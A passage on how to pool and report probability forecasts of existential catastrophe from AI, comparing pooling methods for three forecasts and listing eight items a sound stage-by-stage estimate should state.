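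There are at least four ways to combine the three forecasts into one number. The average of the forecasters' totals is 24.4%, the median is 16.4%, and the geometric mean is 14.5%. Averaging each of their inputs first, then calculating a total, gives 20.8%, which is too low because the forecaster who expects takeover also expects it to end badly. If you were sure that one of the three was right but had no idea which, your probability should be the average of their totals, 24.4%.

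### What a sound estimate reports

An estimate that takes someone from dangerous AI to existential catastrophe should report:

1. What counts as dangerous AI and what counts as catastrophe, with the end date and any conditions on the forecast.
2. The chance of dangerous AI and the step, as separate numbers. A total of 15% could mean 60% × 25% or 20% × 75%, and new evidence about arrival would affect those two forecasts differently.
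3. The probability of each stage given the earlier ones, along with a description of the world the forecaster was imagining by that point.
4. Any common cause that affects several stages, such as the speed of AI progress or the competence of governments, with a separate calculation for each important case.
5. The routes outside the chain, how much they add, and how the forecaster avoided counting any future twice.
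6. A direct estimate of the total, made before multiplying. If the two differ greatly, as they did for Good Judgment's superforecasters, the forecaster should say which one they trust and why.
7. What would have to go right for humanity to survive, and how likely that is. If someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance and then finds only a 40% chance that everything necessary for survival will happen, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.
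8. How far the total moves when each input changes within a plausible range. For a group forecast, it should also say whether the number is an average, a median or a geometric mean, and whether each person's answers stayed together.
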